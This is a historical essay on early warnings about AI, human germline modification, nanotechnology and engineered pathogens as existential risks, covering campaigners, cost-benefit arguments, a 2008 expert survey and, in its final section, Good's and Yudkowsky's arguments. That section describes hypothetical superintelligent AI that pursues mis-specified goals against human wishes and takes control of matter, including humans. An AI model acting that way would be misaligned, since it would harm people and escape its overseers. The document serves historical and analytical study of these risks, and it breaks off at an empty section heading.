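# Early warnings about AI, human gene modification and other technologies as threats to human survival, and how governments received them, 2000–2010

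## What was feared, who raised the alarm, and who in government could hear it

Between 2000 and 2010, a small number of scientists, philosophers and campaigners warned that technologies that were still experimental or theoretical could wipe out humanity or permanently damage it. They worried mostly about artificial intelligence, the genetic modification of people, engineered pathogens, and machines that would build things molecule by molecule, and some also worried about particle accelerators. Very few of them held public office. No ministry or regulator was responsible for the subject, and there was hardly any academic literature on it. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of what academics now call existential risk studies, dates the field's beginning as a unified area of research to a single 2002 paper. One US congressman, Brad Sherman of California, took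 up the issue on his own initiative.

### Existential and global catastrophic risks

*Existential Risks* (2002), by the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, supplied most of the vocabulary. It sorted dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk can be personal, local or global. It is also either endurable, meaning that the victims can recover or find some way to live with the damage, or terminal, meaning that they die or never regain the kind of life they wanted. A car theft is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal, so the bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom accepted that this definition excludes some horrors, such as a world war with conventional weapons, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

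The second half of the definition allows for an existential disaster in which nobody dies. Bostrom used "bangs" for sudden extinctions and "crunches" for futures in which people live on but never develop beyond their present condition. (His other two categories, "shrieks" and "whimpers", covered advanced civilisations that turn out narrow or slowly lose everything of value.) A world that permanently gave up technological development would be a crunch, so anyone who accepts the definition has some reason to reject the most obvious remedy, which is to leave dangerous technologies alone.

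The wider category of global catastrophic risk consists mostly of events that humanity would survive. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection by 25 experts, used the term for anything that could bring death and destruction on a global scale. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page *Global Catastrophic Risks*, for that book and an Oxford conference in July 2008, gave rough limits. An earthquake that killed 10,000 people or did 10 billion dollars of damage would be too small, but an influenza pandemic that killed 10 million people or cost 10 trillion dollars would qualify. A pandemic of that size would come nowhere near ending the species. The institute did not say where between those figures the line fell.

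### Joy, Bostrom and Rees

Most of the later warnings drew on three texts. The first was Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April 2000 issue of the magazine *Wired*. Joy was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems and the developer of Berkeley Unix, an influential operating system, so he was hard to dismiss as an opponent of technology. His main concern, as The Register (2000) summarised it that March, was destructive self-replication arising from genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. A small group could make a virus or a self-copying machine without the rare materials and state factories that a nuclear weapon requires, and the virus or machine would then multiply. Joy wanted to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge" (quoted in Beard and Torres).

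The press seized on a passage that Joy had quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who had killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. More serious critics objected to Joy's remedy. The inventor Ray Kurzweil asked whether anyone would tell millions of cancer patients that research into bioengineered treatments was over because somebody might one day misuse it. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who wrote on technology and society, accused Joy of tunnel vision for projecting the technology forward without considering the social forces that shape how people use it. Bostrom argued that in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, some people would evade a ban on anything that can be made without rare materials or large plants. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach could end humanity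 if it released a machine that copies itself in the wild.

Bostrom's own paper came out in March 2002, when he was in the philosophy department at Yale. It appeared in a journal of the transhumanist movement, whose members hold that people should use technology to overcome their biological limits. The paper had started as a talk at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, a Californian group that promotes nanotechnology, as Bostrom told the group's readers in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. Its central claim is that people have learned to manage danger by trial and error, which is useless against a danger that allows no second trial. He thought it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and he called this a subjective opinion.

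He also ranked the possible bangs, roughly by probability, as a basis for discussion. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology came first, followed by nuclear war, the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and somebody turns it off, badly programmed superintelligence, and an engineered pathogen. Instead of banning technologies, he proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the protective ones, so that vaccines and sensors, for example, arrive before the weapons they guard against. He wanted to speed up superintelligence too, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers sooner or later and a superintelligent adviser could help with the other risks.

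Martin Rees, a cosmologist and Britain's Astronomer Royal, brought the subject to general readers in 2003 with a book published as *Our Final Century* in Britain and *Our Final Hour* in the United States. He thought present civilisation had no better than an even chance of lasting to 2100. He covered nuclear war and asteroids, but gave most of his attention to newer hazards such as bioengineered pathogens, runaway nanomachines and superintelligent computers, and to the harm that a few people could now do by malice or mistake.

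Both titles of Rees's book originally ended in a question mark, according to Tickell (2003), *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a sceptical review by a former British diplomat. The British edition also had a subtitle about a 50-50 threat to "humanity's survival". Rees's even odds were about civilisation, which could collapse and leave many people alive, so the subtitle referred to an existential risk while the sentence inside described a global catastrophic one. About a decade later, Rees made the distinction clear in a conference paper, *Existential Risks*. He wrote that cyber attacks, engineered viruses and similar threats could set civilisation back very badly without killing everyone, and he kept the word "existential" for stranger possibilities, such as an accelerator experiment that destroys the Earth.

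Reviewers doubted Rees's estimate and some of the mechanisms. Tickell pointed to the long history of predicted apocalypses that never came and said he had more faith in human good sense. The physicist Robert Park, in *End of the world?*, for Issues in Science and Technology, put the threat from runaway nanomachines at zero. He wrote that bacteria are already tiny machines that turn their surroundings into copies of themselves, and that in billions of years they have not smothered the planet because they stop when the local food runs out. Rees had conceded that the odds were remote but argued, in a version of Pascal's wager, that even a very small probability must be multiplied by the number of deaths, which might include everyone. Beard and Torres, who are sympathetic to the field, think that Rees's estimate has little scientific value and was useful for the attention it attracted. That seems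 right, since neither Rees's figure nor Bostrom's came from a calculation that a civil servant could check.

### What the technologies could do

Around 2005, each AI program could do only one kind of task. IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing else. Rees still wrote in his conference paper that computers could not match a three-year-old at telling a dog from a cat, or move the pieces on a real chessboard. Those raising the alarm were thinking of the intelligence explosion, a much later stage that no existing program could begin. The British mathematician I. J. Good had proposed in the 1960s that a machine able to improve its own design would quickly far surpass human intelligence.

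People confused two meanings of "nanotechnology". Governments used the word for the new materials, coatings, fine powders and electronics they were funding. The people raising the alarm meant molecular manufacturing, a proposal to build products atom by atom with nanoscale machines. It existed only as drawings and calculations, most of them by the American engineer Eric Drexler. The fear of "grey goo", self-replicating machines that consume the living world, came from this proposal.

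Biology was further along. Researchers could already change DNA at a chosen place in a cell, but the usual method required them to engineer a new protein for every target, which took months of skilled work and thousands of dollars. From 2012, CRISPR replaced the custom protein with a short, cheap strand of RNA, and the technique spread to ordinary laboratories. The term "gene editing" has therefore been used mostly since then. Some specialists used it from about 2005, but campaigners and legislators of that decade spoke of "human genetic modification" or "germline engineering", so a search of the decade's hearings for "gene editing" will find little. The older terms also covered the insertion of whole genes and, as some people used them, cloning. The contested part was germline modification, a genetic change to eggs, sperm or early embryos that descendants inherit, unlike a treatment whose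 effects end with the patient.

People who warned about engineered pathogens could point to an experiment. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice had created a form of mousepox that killed every unprotected animal and, as Bostrom noted, half of the vaccinated ones. The work was soon published openly. An official who asked for evidence in 2005 could be given that paper, but would have been given only arguments about grey goo or an intelligence explosion. When *Wired* revisited Joy's essay in 2008, it found that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had not reached the level his scenario required.

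### The organisations

Five small bodies did much of the campaigning and most of the continuous work.

| Organisation | Founded | Size in the later 2000s | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence | 2000 | A handful of staff, on private donations | To make sure that a self-improving AI would be "friendly" to people |
| Center for Genetics and Society | 2001 | A small professional staff in California | To win bans on human reproductive cloning and germline modification |
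| Center for Responsible Nanotechnology | 2002 | Two founders, Mike Treder and Chris Phoenix, with volunteers | To prepare governments and the public for molecular manufacturing |
| Lifeboat Foundation | Soon after the attacks of September 2001 | Volunteers and a long list of unpaid advisers | To promote defences against existential risks, including refuges in space |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2005 | A small group of researchers at Oxford University, under Bostrom | To study existential risks and humanity's long-term prospects |

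(Beard and Torres give 2005 for the Singularity Institute as well. That is the year in which it moved to California; Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, and two donors had set it up five years earlier.)

A legislator who met all five would have heard conflicting advice. Yudkowsky started his institute to hasten superhuman AI and later turned to its dangers. He and Kurzweil belonged to a movement that called itself singularitarian. By the definition Beard and Torres quote, its followers thought such a transformation was possible and good, and wanted to help it happen. Treder and Phoenix expected molecular manufacturing to arrive whatever anyone did, and wanted it placed under international control beforehand. The Lifeboat Foundation encouraged scientific progress and wanted shields against its misuse.

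The Center for Genetics and Society, by contrast, wanted an absolute legal limit. Its staff feared a new eugenics and a society split between modified and unmodified people more than extinction. They did not object to most medical genetics, but they hoped to stop human enhancement. Transhumanists saw enhancement as a large part of what made the future worth protecting. Even Rees, who did not campaign for enhancement on Earth, thought that settlers on Mars deserved good luck in modifying their children to suit the planet.

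Beard and Torres explain the split by the field's origins. They say its first wave joined transhumanism to a utilitarian ethics that counts more happy lives as a better outcome, so the worst thing about extinction is the loss of a vast future. On those premises, the dangerous technologies are also necessary, and the task is to build them safely. Few people outside the movement shared the premises, and Beard and Torres think most people, including academics, were likely to find the resulting programme absurd. From 2005 to 2010, those raising the alarm had neither a large donor nor a settled discipline behind them. The money came later, with a second wave that brought new research centres from 2012 onwards. This wave grew out of effective altruism, a movement after 2009 to do the most good with one's time and income. A third, more recent wave looks less at single causes of disaster and more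 at the fragility of global systems.

### Who could receive a warning

Scientists had given governments this kind of warning before, from a much stronger position. Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard wrote to President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb in 1939. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) recounts that after the war, veterans of the bomb project helped set up an organisation in Washington to be near decision-makers, and ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* from Chicago to reach the public. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and did groundwork for treaties on nuclear tests, proliferation and biological weapons. These people had built the thing they were warning about, and governments already owned it. Of those who wrote the three texts, only Rees gained comparable standing. In 2005 he became president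 of the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, and a member of the House of Lords.

Researchers could also police themselves, as Paul Berg and other biologists did in the 1970s when they called a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA until they had agreed on precautions. Rees doubted that this would work again, because the research community had become much larger, more international and more exposed to commercial pressure. That left public bodies, each of which could receive a warning only in a particular form.

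- A committee of a legislature can call witnesses and draft a law, on any subject within its jurisdiction that its chair cares about. It may also forget the subject when the chair changes.
- National academies review the science. In the United States this was the work of the National Research Council, which carried out advisory studies for Congress and federal agencies and kept to the question in its contract, so a good deal depended on who had drafted the question.
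- Expert commissions, such as the council on bioethics that President George W. Bush created in 2001, advise on a field over several years. Officials are free to ignore them.
- A court needs a plaintiff, a defendant and a specific act to forbid. It cannot consider a technology in general.
- Forecasting offices do horizon scanning, the organised search for distant or unlikely developments that may need policy. They could entertain almost any idea, and they controlled no budgets or rules but their own.

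None of these had human extinction in its remit. Bostrom identified part of this gap in 2002 and suggested a public watchdog that could order outside review of hazardous physics experiments before they ran. At the time, such reviews were ad hoc and often relied on scientists with a stake in the result.

The US Congress had also given up the body best suited to the task. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, a staff of analysts under a board of six senators and six representatives from both parties, to tell committees what new technologies might do. The office wrote about 750 reports, including one on human gene therapy in 1984. In 1995 a new Republican majority, looking for savings, cut off the office's funding but left the law that established it in force. After that, a committee with a question about a speculative technology could commission a study from the National Research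 Council and wait a year or more, or invite witnesses and judge between them unaided. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, began a few technology assessments of its own in 2002, the first on biometric checks at the border.

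## The argument that extinction risks deserved public money, and the probabilities attached to them

Governments already used cost-benefit analysis to decide whether a safety measure was worth its cost. The method multiplies the chance of a harm by the damage it would do, then compares the result with the cost of prevention. In the mid-2000s the American judge Richard Posner and the economist Jason Matheny applied it to human extinction. If they were right, an official who accepted the method for road safety or medicine should also pay to prevent extinction, however unlikely it was.

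Posner liked to begin with a smaller disaster, the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, which killed about 250,000 people. In *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, Posner (2006) assumed that such a wave comes once a century, which averages 2,500 deaths a year. Sirens, broadcasts and some public education would have cost less than any reasonable value placed on those lives. Moving everyone away from the coast would usually cost too much, because the yearly expense has to be weighed against 2,500 deaths rather than 250,000. In Project Syndicate's *Coping with catastrophic risks*, he added that politicians with short terms of office tend to discount a disaster that will probably happen after they leave. Extinction risk poses the same problem, with a much smaller probability and a much larger loss.

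### Posner's calculation

Posner, a federal appeals judge in Chicago, had helped found the economic analysis of law. His book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004) concentrated on asteroids, bioterrorism, abrupt climate change and a particle accelerator accident. According to *The Big One* (Parson 2007), a long review for economists, he set aside runaway nanomachines and hostile superintelligent machines because he thought they would need decades of further science. The most prominent economic case for spending on extinction risks therefore left out two dangers that Joy, Bostrom and Rees had stressed.

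Posner seldom had a reliable probability for a danger, so he used what he called inverse cost-benefit analysis. He divided the government's yearly spending on the danger by the loss it would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which that spending would be about right. If scientists think the true probability is far higher, the government should spend more.

For extinction, Posner doubled 6 billion deaths to allow for people who would never be born and valued each life at $50,000, for a loss of $600 trillion. The United States was spending about $4 million a year on asteroids, and dividing that by the loss gives an implied yearly probability of roughly 1 in 150 million. Asteroids 10 kilometres across, large enough to kill most or all people, arrive every 50 to 100 million years, so the budget looked reasonable by that comparison. A two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people,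 and the yearly probability of one is about 1 in 250,000. Posner valued these lives at $2 million each, for a loss of $3 quadrillion and an implied probability of about 1 in 750 million. The actual risk was some 3,000 times higher, and he concluded that the government should spend more.

On these figures, human extinction would cost a fifth as much as the deaths of a quarter of humanity. This odd result comes from Posner steeply cutting the value of a life whenever the risk of death falls below one in a million. Parson found none of his reasons for doing so persuasive, but noted that a normal value would have strengthened the case for spending.

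Parson also showed that the method leaves out how much risk an extra dollar removes. Let E be yearly spending, L the loss, and P the probability that remains after the spending. The best budget minimises E + P × L. If P falls in proportion to 1/E^a as spending rises, the best budget satisfies E/L = a × P. Posner's ratio, E/L, therefore gives the right probability only when a equals 1, meaning that doubling the budget halves the risk. If no amount of money can reduce a danger, the right budget is zero, however large the loss. Parson was willing to tolerate this omission in a rule of thumb meant for numbers that are very far apart.

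The implied probability depends as much on what counts as spending. At a Washington think tank in March 2005, Posner described a plague that killed 100 million Americans, at a cost of $1 quadrillion, and compared this with $2 billion a year in federal research spending. That implied a probability of 1 in 500,000, which he thought too low. In *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?*, a report of the talk for the libertarian magazine Reason, Ronald Bailey objected that intelligence work, military action against terrorists and ordinary medical biotechnology also protect people from such an attack. He guessed that the total implied a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Posner had offered no estimate of the actual probability. Posner also told the audience that climate spending implied a 1 in 388,000 chance of abrupt warming. Parson later found an arithmetic error in Posner's book and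 corrected the figure to 1 in 39,000. After further corrections, he thought that climate spending might be about right or as much as ten times too low.

Critics on the left and the right disliked Posner's economic method itself. In *The Accidental Environmentalist* (2005), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling argued that he had written half of a very good book about catastrophe and the limits of economic analysis, and then clung to the analysis anyway. A reviewer for the libertarian Mises Institute called the $600 trillion figure an unintentional reductio ad absurdum. Posner also wanted a "science court" to examine dangerous government research and a federal board with power to forbid it. A review quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The economics of catastrophe* (2004) gave such proposals little chance of adoption in America. Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, argued for precautions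 with less reliance on numbers. He proposed that regulators who do not know the size or likelihood of an irreversible harm should pay to keep open the option of preventing it later.

### Matheny's price for a year of life

Posner had counted one future person for every living one. Matheny counted all of them, in "Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction", a paper of 2007 in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He used asteroids as his example because their frequency was known, and considered a system to find and deflect the dangerous ones over the next century. His inputs were these:

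- The chance of an extinction-level impact within the century is 1 in a million.
- The system costs $20 billion and halves that chance.
- Humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, a span he took from the related species *Homo erectus*, with 10 billion people alive at any time.

The future then contains 16 quadrillion years of human life. Multiplying that by one in a million and then by a half gives the number of life-years the system saves on average, which is 8 billion, at $2.50 each. American health programmes commonly pay more than $100,000 per life-year.

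Any of the inputs could be wrong, but the length of the future has by far the most room for error. With everything else unchanged, it has this effect:

| How long humanity would otherwise last | Expected life-years saved | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 million years | 8 billion | $2.50 |
| 1,000 years | 5 million | $4,000 |
| 100 years | 500,000 | $40,000 |

Even the last row passes the $100,000 test, though only by a factor of two and a half. The result also depends on Matheny's choice not to discount future lives. Economists usually discount future benefits by 3 to 5 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, an endless future is worth only about 33 years of the present, and the cost per life-year rises to about $120,000, which narrowly fails the test, even if the asteroid is due immediately.

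Matheny's case for asteroid defence did not depend on concern for distant generations. In a passage quoted in RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020), he wrote that ordinary values of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on it even if humanity were to die out within a generation. But his one-in-a-million risk, spread over a century, amounts to only 100 expected deaths a year, worth perhaps $500 million. The larger sum must rest on a much higher risk, most likely one that includes smaller, more common impacts. Parson put expected deaths from all asteroids at 1,000 to 10,000 a year, which would justify spending in roughly the range Matheny gave.

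A later update, Newberry's working draft *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (2021), separates the two arguments more clearly. It examines the actual search for asteroids, which had cost about $600 million since the mid-1990s, and assumes a 1 in 20 chance that advance warning would avert the damage. If one counts only impacts that kill a large part of humanity, the search cost about $31,600 per life saved, which is cheap by government standards. If one counts extinction and allows for 100 trillion future people on Earth, the cost per life falls to $18,000. If humanity spreads through the solar system, each dollar saves around 500 million lives. An official could defend the first figure without any theory about the far future. Governments had started this search before Posner or Matheny published, so it cannot count as a success for their argument.

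### The Oxford conference and its survey

Astronomers can use past impacts and the objects they track to estimate how often asteroids hit the Earth. No comparable data existed for a superintelligent computer or an engineered virus, so anyone who wanted to apply Posner's or Matheny's formula to such dangers had to ask people for their opinions. The Future of Humanity Institute did this at its conference at Oxford's Saïd Business School on 17–20 July 2008.

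Crispin Tickell, who had reviewed Rees's book sceptically, gave the opening lecture at the Global Catastrophic Risks conference (2008). Reason's *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* reported that he talked mainly about overpopulation, water and the loss of species, and that the audience was small. The institute paid the reporter's travel costs. The programme also included talks on comets, influenza, insurance, nuclear terrorism and climate, two talks by Yudkowsky, and a lecture by the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener on why societies neglect rare disasters.

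The conference also launched Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which had a foreword by Rees. The book covered asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war alongside AI and molecular manufacturing, and included chapters on how people misjudge such risks and what institutions could do about them. At the conference, Bostrom defended that breadth by arguing that different dangers can kill in the same way, as supervolcanoes, asteroids and nuclear wars all could by cooling the planet, and that a government needs to compare dangers before it can set priorities. Yudkowsky wrote the chapter on AI and Posner the one on public policy. Posner's chapter, *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008), used the example of the New Orleans flood of 2005, to which army engineers had given a yearly probability of 0.33 per cent, or almost 10 per cent over thirty years.

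For the survey, the organisers passed a questionnaire around the participants and asked for their best guess at the chance of each disaster before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers:

| Hazard | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons made by molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
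| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

Respondents thought a natural pandemic that killed a million people was more likely than not, but they thought one that caused extinction was very unlikely. For AI, the median estimates for a billion deaths and for extinction were the same, which suggests that respondents expected few survivors if a superintelligence killed on that scale. The rows should not be added up to reach 19 per cent, because some overlap: the figure for all wars includes nuclear wars.

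The poll is decent evidence of how one small community ranked the dangers in 2008, but not of how large those dangers were. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are probably more worried than most, and the speakers on AI and molecular manufacturing were Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix, who campaigned on those subjects. Sandberg and Bostrom plotted each answer as a dot but did not state how many people had replied. They left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero, and counting those as zeros would have lowered the medians. They warned that the results should be "taken with a grain of salt".

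Officials would also have found the respondents' policy advice hard to use. Many wanted fewer nuclear weapons and better defences against the misuse of biology, and one suggestion was a global body like the UN's climate panel to study catastrophic risk. But on AI and nanotechnology, some told governments not to fund the work, while others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop the technologies first.

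Later estimates have added more opinions but little data. Aird (2020), a database of published figures, has a mean of about 18 per cent a century for total risk, close to the Oxford result. But that mean includes Rees's even odds, which were about civilisation, and Aird warned that many of the estimators had probably seen one another's numbers. Estimates for particular hazards differ enormously. For the following century, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put existential catastrophe from AI at about 10 per cent and from engineered pandemics at about 3 per cent. In a reply, James Fodor gave 0.05 per cent for AI and 0.0002 per cent for extinction by an engineered pandemic, the latter 15,000 times lower than Ord's figure. Ord gave no separate figure for nanotechnology, although nanotechnology weapons had tied with AI at the top of the 2008 poll.

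### The Stern Review's extinction rate

The *Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, published by the British Treasury in October 2006, assumed a 0.1 per cent chance of human extinction each year. The economist Nicholas Stern and his team needed a discount rate to compare the cost of cutting emissions now with the damage avoided over the next two centuries. Economists normally discount the future partly because later generations will probably be richer, and partly because people prefer to have good things soon. Stern's team thought it wrong to give people less weight merely because they are born later. The only reason they accepted for giving them less weight was that they might never exist, so they based this part of the discount rate on the chance of extinction.

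If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90.5 per cent, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance of extinction. In the Review's calculations, the wellbeing of people a century from now therefore kept about 90 per cent of its weight. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, it would have kept about 22 per cent. Critics argued that the low rate accounted for much of the Review's case for early and deep cuts in emissions.

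Stern's team chose the 0.1 per cent as a modelling assumption rather than estimating it hazard by hazard, and they kept it constant, as though no policy could change it. If the Treasury had believed it as a forecast, it would have expected extinction to cause an average of 60,000 British deaths a year, nearly twenty times the number killed on the roads. The Review did not propose to reduce the risk and used it only as a reason to give future people slightly less weight, while Posner and Matheny treated extinction as a loss worth paying to prevent.

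In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) remarked that estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for the century were fairly typical. A footnote cited the earlier 9.5 per cent figure from Stern's team as evidence, beside the Oxford survey. Aird rightly left that figure out of his database, because the team had not meant it as an estimate.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If future people count as much as living people, a very small probability can support almost any conclusion. Bostrom supposed that the Earth would stay habitable for a billion years and support a billion people at a time, which gives 10 million billion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth as much as saving 100 million people. No auditor could check whether a project had reduced the risk by so little, so a government that accepted the calculation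 would have trouble refusing anyone who claimed such a reduction. RealClearScience described a similar calculation that justified spending $750 trillion a year on asteroids, more than nine times the output of the world economy.

Economists had this dispute over climate change. Martin Weitzman of Harvard argued, in what he called a dismal theorem, that some conceivable disasters, however improbable, are so bad that standard cost-benefit analysis breaks down. Bailey's *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* recounted the reply of William Nordhaus of Yale that the theorem implied that the world should pay $10 trillion to remove a one-in-100-billion chance of being hit by an asteroid.

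Bostrom conceded that extremely small chances raise problems that nobody has solved. He had a better answer to the complaint that the probabilities had no data behind them. A risk that is hard to measure may still be large, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion is inside. The analysis that declares a danger negligible may also be wrong. Suppose scientists put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but one such analysis in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the true chance is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then about one in a million, a thousand times their estimate. This is a good reason to distrust very small estimates, but it does not supply a better one, and people can apply it to any danger they can imagine.

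The most useful reply is in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, which argues that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending, even without longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. The paper maintains that a government could defend such a policy to its voters, and that it would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a longtermist policy would.

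The Australian minister and economist Andrew Leigh has now used that version in a lecture of May 2026, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), which relied on work by the economist Charles Jones on AI. Jones (2025) found that some versions of his model justify spending 1 per cent of national output each year to reduce the risk, even if future generations count for nothing. In his main calculation for purely selfish citizens, the figure is above 8 per cent. The reasoning is close to Posner's but uses a normal value of life. At the $9 million that governments often put on a statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $90,000 to each person, and avoiding a one-in-a-million chance is worth $9.

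The recommended budget depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and the cost of reducing the risk is no clearer. AI Impacts' *Costs of extinction risk mitigation* put the cost of removing 0.01 per cent of extinction risk anywhere from $1.1 billion to $3.5 trillion a year. Posner also missed a difficulty by considering his catastrophes one at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society facing several possible disasters should not necessarily prevent them all, even if each prevention programme would pass a cost-benefit test by itself. Leigh wanted economists to start working on the subject, and told his audience that he was not there to advocate any single policy.

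## Artificial intelligence: the warnings and the answer of the AI researchers

Participants at the 2008 Oxford conference put the chance of human extinction from superintelligent AI at 5 per cent, relying on an argument whose central part Good had made in the 1960s. Yudkowsky and the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro extended the argument in two texts published in 2008. That year, the main scientific society for AI researchers set up a panel to look into such fears, and the panel was mostly unconvinced.

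### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might overtake people was older than Good's paper. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. Good, a statistician who had been a codebreaker at Bletchley Park during the war, proposed a mechanism by which machines could overtake people.

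In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) considered a machine that could far surpass every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, the better machine could design one better still, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote him.

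Good did not mean the paper as a warning. It opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and most of it is a theory of how the brain represents meaning, which he offered to help anyone who wanted to build such a machine. He thought somebody would probably build one before 2000. It was 1998 before he wrote that "survival" in the paper's first sentence should perhaps be "extinction".

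Good's definition already contains much of his conclusion, since a machine that beats people at everything must also beat them at designing machines. He did not show that anyone could build the first such machine, or that later improvements would come quickly. If each improvement is harder to find than the one before, the process could slow down and stop.

### Yudkowsky's chapter

Yudkowsky drafted *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* in 2006 as a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, which came out in 2008. He wrote that he could find no major works on the subject to cite.

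He first pointed out that people think about unfamiliar minds by imagining themselves in the same position. This works well enough for other humans, because evolution has given us all much the same emotions, but not for AI, a term that covers an enormous range of possible designs, most of them nothing like us. So you cannot tell whether a machine will be kind or cruel just from knowing that it is intelligent.

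He also argued that people underestimate what intelligence can do because the word makes them think of the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, when they should think of the gap between humans and mice. Human intelligence produced guns and money, yet someone who pictures a superintelligent computer as a bookish genius may assume that a gun or a large sum of money would defeat it.

Yudkowsky argued that what an AI does with its abilities depends on its goals, and that those depend on whoever builds it. He thought it was as much a mistake to infer from an AI's power that it would attack us as to infer that it would cure our diseases, and he called this mistake the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it would also need a reason to, so it does not follow that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes. He used the term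 "Friendly AI" for the knowledge needed to build an AI with goals that are safe for people, and argued that nobody had it.

His main example of how a builder could fail was a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, another writer on superintelligence. Hibbard wanted simple machines to learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness the basic value of much more intelligent machines. But a program trained on smiling faces might also count a tiny drawing of a smiley as one. A weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it passes every test, but once it is powerful enough it can fill the galaxy with microscopic smileys. Hibbard replied that the comparison with an image classifier does not hold for machines that learn from reward in general. By then he had also revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would train the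 machine's idea of happiness.

In the chapter's terms, the smiley case is a technical failure, meaning that the code does not do what its author thinks. A programmer can also write code that works as intended but pursues the wrong goal. For example, an idealist might program an AI to bring about communism, believing that this will make people happy. The AI would continue even after learning that communism made them miserable, because the programmer had made communism its goal instead of happiness.

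Builders could correct such mistakes if an AI improved slowly. Yudkowsky explained why it might improve quickly instead by comparing it to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team assembled in Chicago in 1942 from layers of uranium and graphite. A nuclear reaction dies away if each fission sets off fewer than one further fission on average, but keeps growing until something stops it if the average is above one. He suggested that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement to an AI leads to an average of 0.9994 further ones, a single improvement produces about 1,700 in all and the process ends. At an average of 1.0006 there is no such limit, although the two programs might look almost identical to the people working on them.

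The comparison shows how gradual work could produce a sudden change, but not how fast that change would be. At 1.0006, the number of improvements in each round doubles about every 1,150 rounds. Doubling would take less than 20 minutes if each round lasted a fraction of a second, and more than twenty years if each round needed a week of experiments. Yudkowsky expected the fast version, because electronic circuits run far faster than neurons. He imagined an AI that orders custom proteins from commercial laboratories, uses them to build the first molecular machines, and can soon rearrange matter as it likes. He wrote that the AI need not hate people to harm them, because "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

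He admitted that he could not calculate how likely a sharp jump was. He thought it probable, and he also assumed it as a precaution. That is sensible for somebody designing an AI, but an official deciding whether to spend money needs to know how likely the jump is.

### Omohundro's drives

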